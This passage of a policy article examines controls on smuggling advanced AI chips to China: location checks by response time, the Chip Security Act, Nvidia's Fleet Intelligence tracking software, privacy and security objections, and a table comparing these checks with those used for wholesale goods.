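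Ordinary software is much cheaper. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would cost under $1 million to develop, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for the reference servers. The top of that range is about the factory price of 23 B300 servers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who gained control of a reference server could falsify its measurements, and that smugglers can manipulate the network between server and chip. A determined government could probably defeat the system, but a trader with forty servers would find it harder.

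### Chips in boxes

A server in a crate has no power or network connection, so it can't reply. The method therefore doesn't work from the time a machine leaves the factory until somebody installs it. Most known diversion has happened during that period, including in the Super Micro case.

A missing reply can still be useful if BIS has a registry and knows when to expect a reply. Suppose a country has received 100,000 chips, 97,000 reply quickly enough to rule out China, and 3,000 don't reply. If 500 of those 3,000 have been smuggled and the rest are broken or waiting for power, an inspector who picks one of the 3,000 at random has a one-in-six chance of finding a smuggled chip, compared with one in 200 when picking from all 100,000.

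When the idea of location checks first reached Congress, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks, Fist said, would at least identify the chips that were very likely still in the right place. BIS would still need to make the visits, but it could make far better use of 1,500 of them.

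### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act was not yet law as of 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

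The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, though not necessarily timing checks. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July version of the bill, would have accepted regular on-site audits, timing checks, or certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described a similar choice in November. If the final text keeps this choice, Microsoft might be able to certify its own data centre in Malaysia while a local competitor pays for audits.

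The August 2025 amendment gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, which chips would have to meet before being exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On that schedule, a law passed this month would take effect around the end of 2027. It would not apply to the several hundred thousand chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China.

### Nvidia's software

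On 30 November 2026, without waiting for the law to require it, Nvidia said it would make "neoclouds" outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software estimates a chip's location from data the server reports and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

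The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that customs data suggest Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia has given no start date and has not said what will happen to operators that refuse. The outlet also relayed a report that the signed identity checks work only on Blackwell and newer chips, which would exclude the H100s and H200s in many of the known cases. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype for the H100, so it may be possible to cover older chips too.

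Rajaraman and colleagues point to a more basic weakness, which is that the operator installs the software and can disable or remove it. A neocloud that wants more chips has good reason to leave it running, but that reason doesn't apply to a shell company set up for one order, or to a reseller, which isn't a neocloud. As with the registry, the check depends on somebody following up when a chip stops reporting.

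Some of Nvidia's partners are willing to use its fleet intelligence software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that the company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval. Rudometkin was less happy about the November rule and worried about "vilifying an entire region" when many buyers there had already passed proper checks.

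### Security, privacy and trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the association's objection hard to sustain, at least for newer chips.

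Nvidia had earlier objected on security grounds, saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). That is a good argument against any system that lets an outsider turn a chip off, including the 5G proposal, under which a chip stops computing if it fails its location checks for long enough. A check that only times a chip's reply doesn't need that power, though any new software can contain mistakes.

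Privacy concerns also depend on the design. A timing check shows the seller roughly where a machine is, which an honest buyer has already disclosed. Software that also reports on how the chips are running, as Fleet Intelligence does, could reveal more about a customer's business. Some distrust goes beyond customer data. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, but Nvidia denied building any.

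Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection holds for rented computing power but not for smuggled chips. A chip that should be in Singapore but is in Shenzhen is in the wrong place, whoever uses it.

A system that smugglers can sometimes beat may still be worth having. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that controls built into chips should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. The comparison below applies that standard to the existing methods and their wholesale counterparts.

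| Wholesale check | Counterpart for chips | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Freight forwarders question odd instructions | The same forwarders, with the same legal duty | Strong, but they often don't know the end user |
| Customs product codes | Codes that cover AI servers and office servers together | Weak |
| Advance cargo data | The same filings, plus a US classification number on the first export | Moderate; depends on an honest description |
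| Customs searches in free zones | The same searches | Strong where local law requires a chip permit, otherwise weak |
| Codes scanned at each sale | Serial numbers and cryptographic keys, but no shared registry | Weak now; potentially strong |
| Visits to warehouses and shops | Data centre inspections | Strong for large sites, weak for scattered servers |
| Cameras and seals on stored goods | Video inspections | Moderate |
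| Product recalls | Random requests to return a chip | Moderate in principle; untried |
| Trackers hidden in suspect cargo | The same trackers | Strong, but only for shipments already under suspicion |
| No close equivalent | Location checks by response time | New; useful once a chip is running |
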